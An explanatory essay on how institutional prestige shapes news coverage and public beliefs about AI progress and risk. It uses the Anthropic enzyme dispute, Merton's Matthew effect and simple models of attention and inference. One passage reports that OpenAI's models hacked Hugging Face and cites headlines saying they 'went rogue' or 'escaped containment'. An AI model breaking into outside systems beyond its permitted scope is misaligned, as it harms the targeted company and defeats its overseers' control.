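# Institutional prestige and public perception of AI progress and risk

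## The question and how it can be tested

Institutional prestige is the standing a university, company or researcher has before anyone looks at a particular piece of work. Most people learn about the progress and risks of artificial intelligence (AI) from news and social media rather than from research papers. Much of that news concerns a few famous universities and the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The question is whether news coverage, public belief and government attention follow the prestige of whoever produced a result more closely than the importance of the result.

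Anthropic's announcement *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (23 September 2026) illustrates why this is hard to answer. The company reported that its AI model Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. A long run of repeated DNA sits beside the enzyme's gene, and Anthropic compared the pattern to CRISPR, the bacterial DNA repeats that led to a gene-editing technology. The technology site The Next Web covered the announcement the same day in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on the company's post and a preprint, a paper not yet reviewed by outside experts. Copies of Claude had searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for 21.5 hours and filed 19 reports for humans to read, but nobody knew what the enzyme system does.

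Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had not published any of this work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description and that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026).

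The coverage has at least four possible causes, and this case alone is not enough to separate them. Anthropic may have received more attention because it is better known than the Copenhagen team. But the Copenhagen team had kept its finding to itself, so reporters could not have covered it. Anthropic had also put real work into its announcement, and a discovery by an AI system would probably have made news whoever owned the system.

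### How a result reaches the public

A result usually appears first as a paper or as a post on a company's website. Journal or conference reviewers judge a paper, and if they can see who wrote it, the name may sway them. A company post skips peer review. OpenAI announced a large batch of mathematical results on X on 6 October 2026, and the post drew 15.2 million views. Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, complained that the initial report left out the procedure, the model's architecture and the failure rate, and would never pass peer review. A little-known group could post an equally brief report, but it would start with a much smaller audience.

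Next a press office writes a press release, or a company invites reporters to a call. Scholars of journalism call this material an information subsidy: text, quotations and pictures that lower the cost of producing a news story. Well-funded institutions can supply more of it, and they can add other people's prestige to their own. Anthropic's post quoted Feng Zhang of MIT and the Broad Institute, a pioneer of CRISPR, who found the work "genuinely intriguing". Hype, meaning claims about a technology that go beyond the evidence, can also enter here, because the release's writers want the result to sound important. These steps do not always come in order. Anthropic put its preprint on its own site along with the announcement, and the paper reached the public server bioRxiv only on 11 October, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026). The dispute over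 who had seen the pattern first had begun two weeks earlier.

Then a reporter or editor decides whether there is a story. Few of them can check a proof or a DNA analysis themselves, so they look for cues. In science news generally, one cue is the journal's reputation, which often shapes what reporters choose to cover. Ely (2025) interviewed the journalism researcher Alice Fleerackers about this in *When Prestige Trumps Quality in Science Reporting*. In AI news the cue is often a company's name, and companies also prompt many of the stories. Nielsen, in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, cites a 2018 study in which nearly 60% of the British articles on AI centred on industry products, initiatives or announcements.

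A result can spread on social media before, after or without news coverage. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) found that both Twitter and mainstream outlets favour papers from highly ranked institutions. A prominent name can also help criticism spread. The biologist Lucas Harrington wrote a post arguing that finding an odd cluster of genes is often the easy part. The post went viral and the chief executive of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed it, according to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review. Altmetrics count online mentions of a paper in news, blogs, social media and policy documents. They measure only attention, so a paper that thousands of people mock can score very well.

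Officials often learn of a result late, through a newspaper cutting, a line in a briefing or a visit from a company's staff. A well-known name may determine who gets the meeting. This is a form of agenda-setting, which means influence over which issues get attention rather than what anyone decides about them. InternetUA's *Авторки MIT Technology Review закликали критично оцінювати заяви про ШІ* (2026) reports that hundreds of mathematicians were worried enough to sign a joint statement asking policymakers to listen to specialists and not only to press releases and popular articles.

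### A simple model of attention

Saying that a result got too much attention requires some idea of how much it deserved. Significance here means how much a result changes what people know or can do, regardless of who produced it. *Does publicity in the science press drive citations?* (Antonoyiannakis, 2021) describes a similar standard used by the editors of the journal *Physical Review Letters*. They consider a result important if it substantially advances a field, opens a significant new area, or solves a critical outstanding problem or takes a crucial step toward solving it. Antonoyiannakis admits that words like "substantially" leave a good deal to the editor's judgement.

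Whether a result is correct is a separate question from how important it is. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had solved a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize. In a later article, Scientific American did not dispute the solution but asked whether this was the problem mathematicians cared about most.

Now suppose that the attention a result gets, A, is a sum:

A = p·P + s·S + m·M + e

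P is the prestige of the source, S the significance of the result, M the amount of publicity work behind it, and e everything else, such as a slow news day. The small letters are weights. Prestige bias, the extra attention that work gets because of its source when significance is equal, corresponds to p. (A real newsroom is surely less tidy. Most papers get no coverage at all, and a name may count for more when nobody can judge the work.)

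The obvious way to look for prestige bias is to compare famous and obscure institutions and see who gets more coverage. But the difference between their averages is

raw gap = p·(gap in P) + s·(gap in S) + m·(gap in M)

and a count of news stories reveals only the total. Take some invented numbers. Results from a famous lab get ten stories each on average and results from an unknown lab get three, so the raw gap is seven. Perhaps the famous lab's results really are more significant, and this accounts for four of the seven stories. Perhaps it also issues more press releases, and these account for two. That leaves one story for the name. The same seven would appear if the two labs' results were equally significant, their publicity were equal, and the name did everything.

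*Gender and Prestige Bias in Coronavirus News Reporting* (2023) is a real example of a raw gap. It compares universities' places in a world ranking with how often the news mentioned them, and finds a Spearman correlation of −0.379. This statistic measures how closely two orderings agree, on a scale from −1 to 1. It is negative here because the best university has the lowest rank number. Higher-ranked universities got more mentions, though the relation was far from perfect. The paper calls this prestige bias, but highly ranked universities may also employ more experts, publish more research on a new virus and run larger press offices, and the correlation doesn't separate these factors from prestige.

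A confounder is a variable that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. In *Citation advantage of Open Access articles likely explained by quality differential*, Davis (2007) suggested article quality as a possible confounder in a study where free-to-read articles had received more citations than paywalled ones. Davis noted that the media had covered 15% of the free articles and 8% of the others. If the free articles were better to begin with, their quality could have led to both the coverage and the citations, even if free access had no effect.

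Publicity causes a further difficulty because it can itself result from prestige. Suppose the famous lab in the invented example can afford its extra press releases only because it is famous. Then the two stories that came from them are an indirect effect of prestige, and the name is responsible for three stories out of seven rather than one. An analyst who compares only labs with equal publicity will miss those two stories. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) reserves "bias" for a direct causal effect that people consider unjustified, and uses "disparity" for a difference that can also arise indirectly. It adds that data cannot establish whether an effect is justified, because that is an ethical question. A reporter who cannot judge a paper and trusts the university's name will produce a positive p, but people can still disagree about whether that was a mistake or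 a sensible guess.

### Why citations are a poor yardstick

Nobody can measure S directly, so researchers often use citation counts instead, assuming that a paper has some value if other scientists build on it. But prestige raises citations too. The sociologist Robert Merton used the name "Matthew effect" for the tendency of credit to go to those who already have it. Publicity also seems to raise citations. Antonoyiannakis describes a 1991 study by Phillips and colleagues, in which medical articles covered by the New York Times drew more citations than a control group in each of the ten years after publication. During a 12-week strike in 1978, the Times kept producing a limited edition but didn't sell it to the public, and the articles it covered in those weeks got no citation advantage. This suggests that the extra citations came from people reading the coverage, and not just from reporters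 picking better papers, though the evidence comes from one newspaper and a few weeks.

Other evidence suggests that selection matters more than exposure. Antonoyiannakis compared the ways editors drew attention to papers published in *Physical Review Letters* from 2008 to 2012. Papers whose importance an invited expert explained in a commentary gained about 58 extra citations over seven years. Papers whose pictures appeared on the journal's cover, which editors choose mainly for looks, gained about 10, which was not statistically significant. So citations do reflect importance, at least as editors see it. But editors generally know who wrote a paper, so prestige may influence their judgement.

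In AI research, too, the effect of promotion is hard to separate from the quality of the work. *AI/ML Influencers Have a Place in the Academic Process* (2024) compared papers shared by AK, a popular Twitter account, with a matched control group. The shared papers had a median of 24 citations, and the control papers had a median of 14. The account may have caused some of the difference, or its owner may be good at picking papers that would have been cited more anyway.

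Two teams can find the same thing and receive different numbers of citations. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used a shared database of protein structures to identify teams that were racing to the same discovery. The losers received 21% fewer citations. Part of that difference is surely a reward for coming first, though a second report arguably also adds less to what people know.

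The model lets us work out what happens if a study uses citations to measure significance anyway. Suppose that citations equal significance plus a bonus for prestige, C = S + k·P. Substituting C − k·P for S in the equation for attention changes the weight on prestige from p to p − s·k. The study will therefore underestimate prestige bias, because it counts part of the bias as merit. Noise in the citation counts can have the opposite effect. If citations measure significance only roughly, and famous institutions do produce more significant work, the study will attribute some of that significance to the institution's name. It is often hard to tell which error is larger. News coverage can also bring citations, so a count made years after the news partly measures the coverage.

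### What can go wrong, and in which direction

Attention can be out of line with significance in several ways, and they call for different evidence.

- **The wrong results get noticed.** A minor result gets wide coverage while more significant ones are available. To show this, one has to compare results with each other.
- **A right result gets overstated.** The finding is real but the claim about it is too strong. Here one compares the claim with the paper. MIT Technology Review took roughly this view of the enzyme story: narrowing 200,000 candidates to a few was legitimate scientific work, and calling it a discovery went too far.
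- **An important result gets missed.** This is the hardest to study, because an archive of news stories contains no record of the stories that nobody wrote.

Prestige bias can plausibly lead reporters both to give a famous lab's minor results too much coverage and to neglect other labs' work, since covering one leaves less time for the other. Results can be overstated even when the lab is not famous.

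This probably leads the public to think AI is more advanced or more dangerous than it is sometimes, but not always. In the column that InternetUA summarises, the writers object that the media treated hacking incidents involving AI companies' models as signs of dangerous autonomy, while security experts blamed careless practice at OpenAI. If those experts are right, the coverage made the models look more independent than they were. But overstatement can also lead people to underestimate AI. MIT Technology Review observed that once people argue about whether Claude itself made a discovery, the only answers left are breakthrough or bust. A reader who settles on "bust" may overlook what the system did. Unreported results can mislead in either direction too. AI will look safer than it is if nobody reports a little-known group's finding that a safety method fails, and more dangerous than it is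 if the unreported finding is that the method works.

There are three main views about what drives attention. The first is that reputation does, so work under a famous name gets attention that the same work would not get under another name. The second is that reputation is a fair guide to importance, and famous institutions get more coverage mostly because they do more significant and more reliable work. The third is that attention goes to whoever puts the most effort and skill into publicity, famous or not.

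In the model, these views correspond to a large p, a large gap in S and a large m, and all three predict that famous institutions will get more coverage. Their predictions differ when one term varies and the others stay fixed. If an experimenter shows people the same text under two names, significance and publicity stay fixed, so any difference in response comes from the name. A newspaper strike removes publicity without changing the research papers the newspaper would have covered. Such opportunities are rare in newsrooms and rarer still in AI news, so much of the best evidence comes from reviewers of scientific papers and from health reporting.

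## The view that reputation decides what gets noticed

The classic case for this view is about how scientists judge one another, not how journalists cover them. Merton, in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968), relied largely on the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates in the United States. The laureates repeatedly told her that eminent scientists get too much credit and unknown ones too little. One physicist said the world "tends to give the credit to" people who are already famous. Merton trusted this testimony partly because the laureates had benefited from the pattern and had no grievance.

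He found it mainly when a famous and an obscure scientist write a paper together or make the same discovery independently. The famous scientist gets more of the credit, even though the two contributions are roughly equal. When one physicist was unknown, it irritated him to see a famous man get the credit for something he had also worked out. Once he was famous himself, he suspected that he was getting credit for other people's ideas.

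Twenty years later Merton added a case with citation counts in *The Matthew Effect in Science, II*. The geneticists R. C. Lewontin and J. L. Hubby had published a pair of papers back to back in one journal. They had done all the work together and took turns as first author, Hubby on the paper that described a method and Lewontin on the paper that applied it to natural populations. Other scientists cited Lewontin's paper about 525 times and Hubby's about 310. The two men thought Lewontin's was cited more because population geneticists, the intended readers, already knew him. That may be right, but population geneticists might also have more use for results about populations than for a laboratory method.

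An accident involving the physicist Lord Rayleigh came closer to an experiment. His name was missing from a manuscript, and a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science rejected it as the work of a crank. When the members learned who had written it, they decided it had merits after all.

A famous scientist can even get credit for a paper that somebody else signed. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane thought his student S. K. Roy deserved about 95% of the credit for some experiments on rice. But Roy had no doctorate, and Haldane expected people to conclude that "either the research is no good, or I did it."

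In the second half of the Bible verse that the Matthew effect is named after, those who have little lose even that. Rossiter (1993), in *The Matthew Matilda Effect in Science*, applied this half to women scientists who had been denied credit, and proposed the name "Matilda effect" after the suffragist Matilda J. Gage. Merton's 1968 article is arguably an example, since he conceded in 1973 that he had used so much of Zuckerman's material that the article "should have appeared under joint authorship".

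### How a small lead persists

Recognition for one piece of work brings a scientist or laboratory money, equipment and good students, which help them produce work that earns more recognition. Merton called this cumulative advantage. He reported that six American universities had produced 22% of doctorates in the physical and biological sciences but 69% of the PhDs who later won Nobel prizes. He thought that prestige had drawn the most promising students to such universities, so unearned credit does not fully explain the gap.

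An invented example shows how an early lead can last. Two equally good papers appear in the same week. One has a famous author and starts with two mentions online, and the other starts with one. After that, the chance that a new mention goes to a paper equals that paper's share of the existing mentions. People repeat what they have already seen, without judging the work or looking at the author again.

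The fourth mention goes to the famous author's paper with probability 2/3, which gives it three mentions out of four. With probability 1/3 it goes to the other paper, and then each has two out of four. So the expected share of the famous author's paper is

(2/3)·(3/4) + (1/3)·(2/4) = 2/3

The same holds at every later step. If the paper has *a* of the *N* mentions so far, it can expect *a* + *a*/*N* out of *N* + 1 after the next one, and

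(*a* + *a*/*N*) / (*N* + 1) = *a*/*N*

The expected share therefore stays at two thirds however long the process runs. The lead of one mention grows to an expected lead of 100 by the time there are 300 mentions, even though the papers are equally good.

This is an average over many possible runs. In any single run, the share moves around a lot at first and then settles, and it can settle at almost any value. With these starting numbers, the paper that began behind ends up ahead in a quarter of runs.

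Under proportional growth, the leader's expected share stays the same. For the poor to become "relatively poorer", as Merton put it, new mentions must favor the leader more strongly. Suppose each paper's chance of getting the next mention is proportional to the square of its existing mentions, perhaps because a website puts popular items at the top. The famous author's paper then gets the fourth mention with probability 4/5, and its expected share rises from 0.67 to 0.70. In the long run, one of the two papers gets almost all the mentions.

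Merton also noted in 1988 that gaps widen only "until dampened by countervailing processes". Suppose that, in the example with proportional growth, one mention in ten comes from someone who ignores the counts and chooses between the two papers by tossing a coin. The expected share then drifts towards one half, but it is still about 58% after 3,000 mentions.

This makes prestige bias harder to measure. The author's name caused the whole expected lead by affecting only the first three mentions, so a researcher who tested readers' response to the name after that would find no effect.

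### Why reporters lean on names

*The role of the Matthew effect in science*, a 2006 review paper, examines why scientists keep giving extra credit to eminent colleagues when even those who benefit regard the practice as a pathology. Lack of time is probably part of the reason. Merton cited a finding that a chemist reads only about 0.5% of the articles in chemistry journals. Scientists therefore use cues, including an author's reputation, to decide what to read. Among psychologists, the author's identity accounted for 15% to 23% of article choices.

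These readers were experts in the field. If experts use names to save time, science reporters have more reason to, because they may cover genetics one day and computing the next, with a deadline each day.

Well-known names also add to a story's news value in their own right. In a 1965 study of foreign news, Johan Galtung and Mari Holmboe Ruge listed twelve factors that help an event become news, including the involvement of elite nations and elite people. Tony Harcup and Deirdre O'Neill revised the list for British newspapers in 2001 and again in 2017, and both versions include "the power elite", which covers powerful organisations as well as people. Other scholars call this news value "eliteness", which in science news can mean a mention of a famous university or journal.

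Favoring stories about powerful countries and companies isn't always prestige bias, since what they do often affects more people. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT, hundreds of millions of users may notice, so a reporter who covers the change and ignores a similar one at a tiny company is responding partly to the consequences. There is more reason to suspect bias when the story is about a theorem or a pattern in DNA, because the finding is worth the same whoever made it.

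The clearest evidence on reporters' habits is about journals. Alice Fleerackers, Laura Moorhead and Juan Pablo Alperin interviewed 23 health, science and environmental journalists about how they avoid untrustworthy journals. The journalists relied largely on a journal's reputation and their familiarity with it, and also on how professional the writing looked. Most showed little awareness that these habits might steer them away from small, new or open-access journals, especially those in the Global South. Reporters also use the impact factor, according to Ely's article on Fleerackers's work. The impact factor is the average number of citations a journal's recent articles receive, and it can be a poor guide to any single article.

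All of this concerns science news in general. But a reporter can at least infer from a respected journal's name that expert reviewers have accepted the paper, which a company's name on its own website does not show. A reporter who treats the two names alike is relying on the company's judgment of its own work.

### The argument applied to AI

In *Don't be fooled by this summer of AI hype*, Gebru and Bender (2026) criticized the AI companies and the reporters who cover them. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, and Emily Bender directs a computational linguistics laboratory at the University of Washington. MIT Technology Review published their essay on 22 September 2026.

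Gebru and Bender complained that the media breathlessly covered each of the big AI stories of the preceding months, and that many reports copied AI companies in describing software as if it were a person. Anthropic had claimed that its model Claude Mythos was better than most security experts at finding software vulnerabilities. OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and then Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced mathematical breakthroughs, whose novelty Gebru and Bender disputed. An engineer left Anthropic, saying that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and gambling with everyone's future.

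Gebru and Bender objected especially to terms such as "superintelligence" and "rogue models". These terms treat the product as the actor, which makes it sound superhuman and draws attention away from the company's responsibility. Even a frightening story can therefore work as an advertisement, a problem that other critics call criti-hype. According to InternetUA, Gebru and Bender also observed that programming and mathematics are convenient fields for tuning models because the answers can be checked. They presumably meant that success there is a poor guide to how the models will do in other fields.

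The headlines about Hugging Face support their point about language. Cybernetic Forests' *The System From Nowhere* quotes three of them. The Washington Post wrote that OpenAI's models "went rogue", and Wired wrote that they "escaped containment". The New York Times also used "went rogue", but attributed the claim to OpenAI. None of them mentioned that OpenAI had removed the model's cybersecurity blocks and tested it on a machine with a live network connection.

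It is less clear that OpenAI's fame was the reason. An AI system that hacks a well-known company is news even if an obscure firm built it. A small firm with a good press office might also have persuaded reporters to use the same phrase. The headlines are about as consistent with publicity deciding what gets noticed as with reputation deciding it.

Some journalists do check what the companies tell them. MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction*, a 2025 package, had specialist reporters examine what generative AI could and couldn't do. The Gebru and Bender essay spread quickly, with a Ukrainian summary the next day, a Japanese edition the day after, and a Turkish translation, Bianet's *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın* (2026), within a week. Gebru and Bender were already well known for a 2021 paper that called language models "stochastic parrots", and the magazine carries MIT's name,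 so unknown critics with the same argument would probably have reached fewer people.

The view that reputation decides what gets noticed is compatible with AI being capable. Tech Policy Press' *Stochastic Flocks and the Critical Problem of Useful AI* defends the "stochastic parrots" description but warns critics not to deny that many people find the models useful. Companies can exaggerate while making real advances. A famous lab's result might be important and still get more attention than an equally important result from elsewhere.

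In *Deconstructing AI Hype*, Chowdhary, Zhang and Green (2026) went further, objecting to hype for its effects, regardless of its accuracy. They define hype as industry-led, speculative stories that present AI as transformative, inevitable and urgently necessary. They argue that these stories help bring about what they call entrenchment, in which power and resources concentrate in the AI industry, AI spreads rapidly through other sectors, and the public has little say over AI's direction.

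This changes what would count as good coverage. If a company makes a great discovery and newspapers give it exactly the space it deserves, there is no prestige bias. But the coverage could still help the company raise money and win contracts, and so add to the entrenchment that worries Chowdhary and colleagues.

Their argument also resembles the idea of cumulative advantage. Attention brings investment, which pays for computers and researchers, and these produce results that attract more attention. After a few rounds, the famous companies may really be doing the most important work. A reporter who chooses what to cover by a company's fame will then often choose well, though partly because earlier reporters chose the same way.

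### The disagreement over remedies

Gebru and Bender want policymakers and the public to listen to independent experts and resist the companies' sense of urgency. They also want more attention paid to how data centres affect the climate, health, electricity prices and water, as InternetUA reports. In an interview with Goodman (2026), *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, Gebru said she wants the companies held liable under existing laws. She also accused them of "a ploy for regulatory capture", an industry gaining control of the rules meant to restrain it.

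Chowdhary and colleagues argue that the right response to hype "is not literacy, but contestation", by which they mean undermining the legitimacy of the people who spread it and building collective power behind other plans for AI. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) warns that an institution's own justifications may set the terms of a purely technical debate. It advises people who challenge an AI system to document the harm and who caused it, and to work early with journalists or advocacy groups.

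Others still support AI literacy. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) agrees that technology companies profit from confusion and public fear, but recommends better technical literacy, along with regulation, accountability for institutions and democratic input. In *AI Literacy*, Lund and Teel (2026) argue that current teaching treats people as consumers of AI, and they want it to prepare people to question these systems and help govern them instead.

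The choice of remedy depends partly on why reporters and officials follow well-known names. If they do so because they can't check the work, more knowledge and independent experts should help. If they do so because the companies control access to the newest models and have a great deal of money, knowing more may change little. Both explanations are probably true to some extent.

Each remedy also has a weakness. A campaign against the company's legitimacy won't tell an official whether a model can break into a hospital's computers, and the official needs an accurate answer whoever benefits from it. Relying on experts can bring reputation back in. The coronavirus coverage described earlier mentioned highly ranked universities more often, so a reporter looking for an independent expert may well start with one from a famous university.

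### How large is the effect?

The main objection is that these arguments explain how reputation could decide what gets noticed without showing how often it does. Merton conceded that "next to nothing is known" about how often journal editors and referees favour eminent authors, and described the subject as largely anecdote and "heavily motivated gossip". The laureates' memories and Rayleigh's missing name show that the effect exists, but not whether it is common. Even in the figures for psychologists, something other than the author's identity accounts for more than three quarters of reading choices.

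There is less evidence for the AI version of this view. Gebru and Bender's examples come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so they offer no comparison with equally important work from an unknown group. Chowdhary and colleagues study the effects of hype, and their argument doesn't depend on how much of the attention is due to a well-known name.

A defender of the view can reply that small biases compound. Suppose a famous name makes a result 10% more likely to get through each of five steps: the reviewers, the press office, the reporter, social media and an official's staff. Since 1.1⁵ is about 1.61, the famous lab's result is 61% more likely to reach the official, although no single step looks very unfair. A small study of one step could easily miss a 10% effect.

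The calculation assumes that the advantages multiply, but a reporter who already knows that a paper appeared in a top journal may give no further weight to the author's university. The 10% is also invented. With 1% at each step, the famous lab's advantage would be only about 5%. To replace such guesses with data, Merton suggested comparing how soon and how widely others cite papers by scientists of very different rank who independently made the same discovery.

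## The view that reputation is a fair guide to importance

If the famous labs do most of the important work, a reporter who follows their names will usually find the important stories. On this view, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have mostly earned their coverage. On a milder version, reporters do respond to the name itself, but they are right to, because it is some evidence about work they can't judge.

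### What companies and universities produce

*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared companies with universities. It sorted the teams behind hundreds of thousands of AI conference papers from 1995 to 2020 into industry-only, academic-only and mixed. It also used a list of 173 notable language and vision models.

Industry's lead is clearest in model development. Around 2012, academic teams made most of the models that set new performance records. In 2022, industry teams made 25 such models and academic teams made two. Universities publish far more papers than companies, so the gap per paper is even wider.

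Company papers also drew more citations. Among papers from 2015, those by industry-only teams were 74% more likely than academic ones to be in the most-cited tenth five years later. Bigger or more senior teams could explain this, so Liang and colleagues adjusted for team size, years of experience, subfield, and the authors' h-index. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) If they used natural logarithms, their estimates imply that industry papers got about 30% more citations before these adjustments and 20% more after.

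Academic teams scored higher on novelty, and in 2020 the median score of their papers was 2.8 times that of industry papers. Liang and colleagues rated a paper as more novel when its reference list paired publication venues that appear together less often than chance would predict. One paper that scored as highly novel combined Bayesian statistics with neural networks to read chest X-rays.

Unusual combinations aren't necessarily important. But in other sciences, novel papers tend to catch up in citations, and the academic AI papers did not. Liang and colleagues suggest that AI may move so fast that papers become obsolete before anyone notices them. If that is right, some of these papers may have received fewer citations because too few people read them, not because they lacked merit, which would support the view that reputation decides.

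The comparison is also between sectors, not between famous and obscure institutions. Stanford is more famous than most companies that publish AI research. The results support giving attention to companies in general, but to the frontier labs in particular only to the extent that those labs are responsible for industry's lead.

### Who holds the leading models and the compute

A few well-known companies account for much of that lead in the newest models. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counted 95 notable models from 2025. Companies made 87, universities made one, and collaborations and other bodies made the rest. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and the Chinese company Alibaba 11.

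One reason is compute, the computing power used to develop and run AI. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the field, estimates the compute of five frontier developers at the end of 2025 in units of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. The median estimates were 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind and 1.19 million for Anthropic, with Meta's lab and SpaceXAI behind them. The ranges are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have had more than OpenAI. A million H100s could support dozens of training runs the size of GPT-4's at the same time.

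Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure has also grown quickly, from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Josh You in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's compute at the end of 2025, and that the top developers together probably used less than half. Much of the rest also belongs to very large companies. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total, and they rent some of it to AI labs. A university group with a brilliant idea for a frontier model would probably have to persuade one of these companies to help. A group with a theorem or a method for testing models is in a better position, because that work may need far less compute.

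The best scores also belong to famous labs. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Google third in a separate ranking in mid-November 2026.

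The order within this group changes often. GPT-4 led the Epoch index for about a year after its release in March 2023. By mid-2026, no later model had led for much more than three months, according to Epoch AI. Less famous developers are not far behind. Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, from May 2026, scored about the same as Google's Gemini 3 Pro from six months earlier. A lab's reputation is therefore a good guide to whether it is near the front, but not to whether it is ahead in a given month.

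Leading a benchmark index also doesn't make every claim about a model true. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch's index.

### The argument from inference

The milder version of the view concerns what a reporter should conclude from a group's name. Suppose, using invented numbers throughout, that 20% of a top lab's announcements are major advances, compared with 1% of announcements from unknown groups. The reporter makes a quick check, perhaps by calling one expert, that passes 90% of major advances and 10% of other announcements.

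If a top lab's announcement passes, the chance that it is a major advance is

(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.10) = 0.18 / 0.26 ≈ 69%

For an unknown group's announcement, it is

(0.01 × 0.90) / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.10) = 0.009 / 0.108 ≈ 8%

The reporter applied the same check to both groups but still has good reason to believe the well-known one more. Most of the unknown group's announcements that pass the check are false alarms, because so few of its announcements were real advances.

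More checking can make up for the lack of a famous name. Each passed check multiplies the odds that a result is a real advance by nine, since a real advance is nine times as likely to pass as anything else. Passing a second independent check raises the unknown group's chance to 45%, and passing a third raises it to 88%, which is higher than the top lab's chance after one. In this example, a famous name raises the odds about as much as one and a half passed checks.

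A stricter check also helps. If only one in a thousand announcements that weren't major advances passed, an announcement that passed would have a 90% chance of being a major advance if it came from an unknown group, and more than 99% if it came from the top lab. Computer verification of a proof, which is possible for some of the mathematical results of 2026, is about this strict a test of whether a claim is true, but it can't establish whether the claim matters. The case for relying on reputation is therefore strongest for the claims that are hardest to check.

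### What the same rule misses

There are many more unknown groups than top labs. Suppose the top labs make 100 announcements in a year and everyone else makes 10,000.

| | Top labs | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Announcements | 100 | 10,000 |
| Major advances | 20 | 100 |
| Major advances that pass the check | 18 | 90 |
| Other announcements that pass | 8 | 990 |
| Chance that one that passes is a major advance | 69% | 8% |

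Of the 120 major advances, 100 come from outside the top labs. A reporter who covers only the top labs will miss all 100, despite reasoning correctly about each announcement.

For a single reporter, the rule may still be the best available. A reporter with time for 26 stories can cover every top-lab announcement that passes, and 18 of them will be major advances. If the reporter instead picked 26 at random from the other announcements that pass, about two would be major advances.

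But if every newsroom follows the rule, they all cover the same 26 announcements, and the public hears of 18 of the 120 major advances. The twentieth newsroom to cover them adds very little. It would serve its readers better by checking a second time the 1,080 announcements from elsewhere that passed the first check. That would leave 180, of which 81 would be major advances. Somebody would still have to make the first 10,000 checks, though, and no newsroom could make that many.

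A defender of this view can object that the example counts all major advances equally, even though 18 widely used products from the top labs may matter more than 100 research findings from elsewhere.

Real publication counts are also lopsided, though much less so. Universities produced 68% of AI publications in 2024 and companies 11.5%, according to Stanford HAI. An older brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that papers solely by university authors had been a stable majority of each year's 100 most-cited machine learning papers since 2010, even though corporate papers attracted more citations on average.

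The rule can also perpetuate itself, because reporters who never check unknown groups cannot learn that the 1% figure was too low or has since risen. The balance between universities and companies changed completely in the decade after 2012, so such an estimate can quickly go out of date.

### Counting reputation twice

The 20% and 1% presumably come from a record of which past announcements turned out to be important. If people judged those announcements partly by who made them, the record already reflects reputation, and a reporter who uses it to justify trusting an institution's name counts reputation twice.

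Suppose that only 10% of the top lab's announcements were major advances, but its fame led people to count another 10% as major. Suppose also that 2% of the unknown groups' announcements were major advances, but half of those went unrecognized. After one successful check, the correct probability that an announcement is a major advance is then 50% for the top lab and 16% for an unknown group, while the reporter believes 69% and 8%. The name is still informative, but much less so than the reporter thinks.

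The check can have the same fault, because an expert on the telephone usually knows whose work it is and may be more generous to a famous lab. If 20% of the lab's announcements are major advances, as originally assumed, but the expert passes 30% of the lesser ones instead of 10%, the chance that an announcement that passes is a major advance falls from 69% to 43%. The reporter has no way to notice this.

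Some of the evidence for the view is open to this objection. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that people might cite papers from large companies "because they seem more reliable". They also found that industry teams disproportionately cite other industry teams. Their adjustment for the h-index doesn't solve the problem, because the h-index measures researchers' citation records, not their employer's fame. Even the lists of notable models use citations as one of several grounds for inclusion.

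A different set of papers gives some reason to doubt that a company's name automatically brings citations. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) examined about 9,000 AI papers whose authors had also released their code. Purely academic papers drew more citations than purely industrial ones, and papers by mixed teams drew the most. If a company's name were enough to bring citations, the industrial papers should have drawn more than the academic ones. But only about 5% of the sample was purely industrial, and the result also counts against the claim that industry's papers have more impact.

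The companies' code, however, got more stars on GitHub, where programmers share software and star the projects they like. Houssard suggests that work with industry authors catches on quickly because it may be more useful right away or because the companies may be better at promoting it. Their code also came with more pictures, examples and documentation, which arguably both made it more useful and helped promote it.

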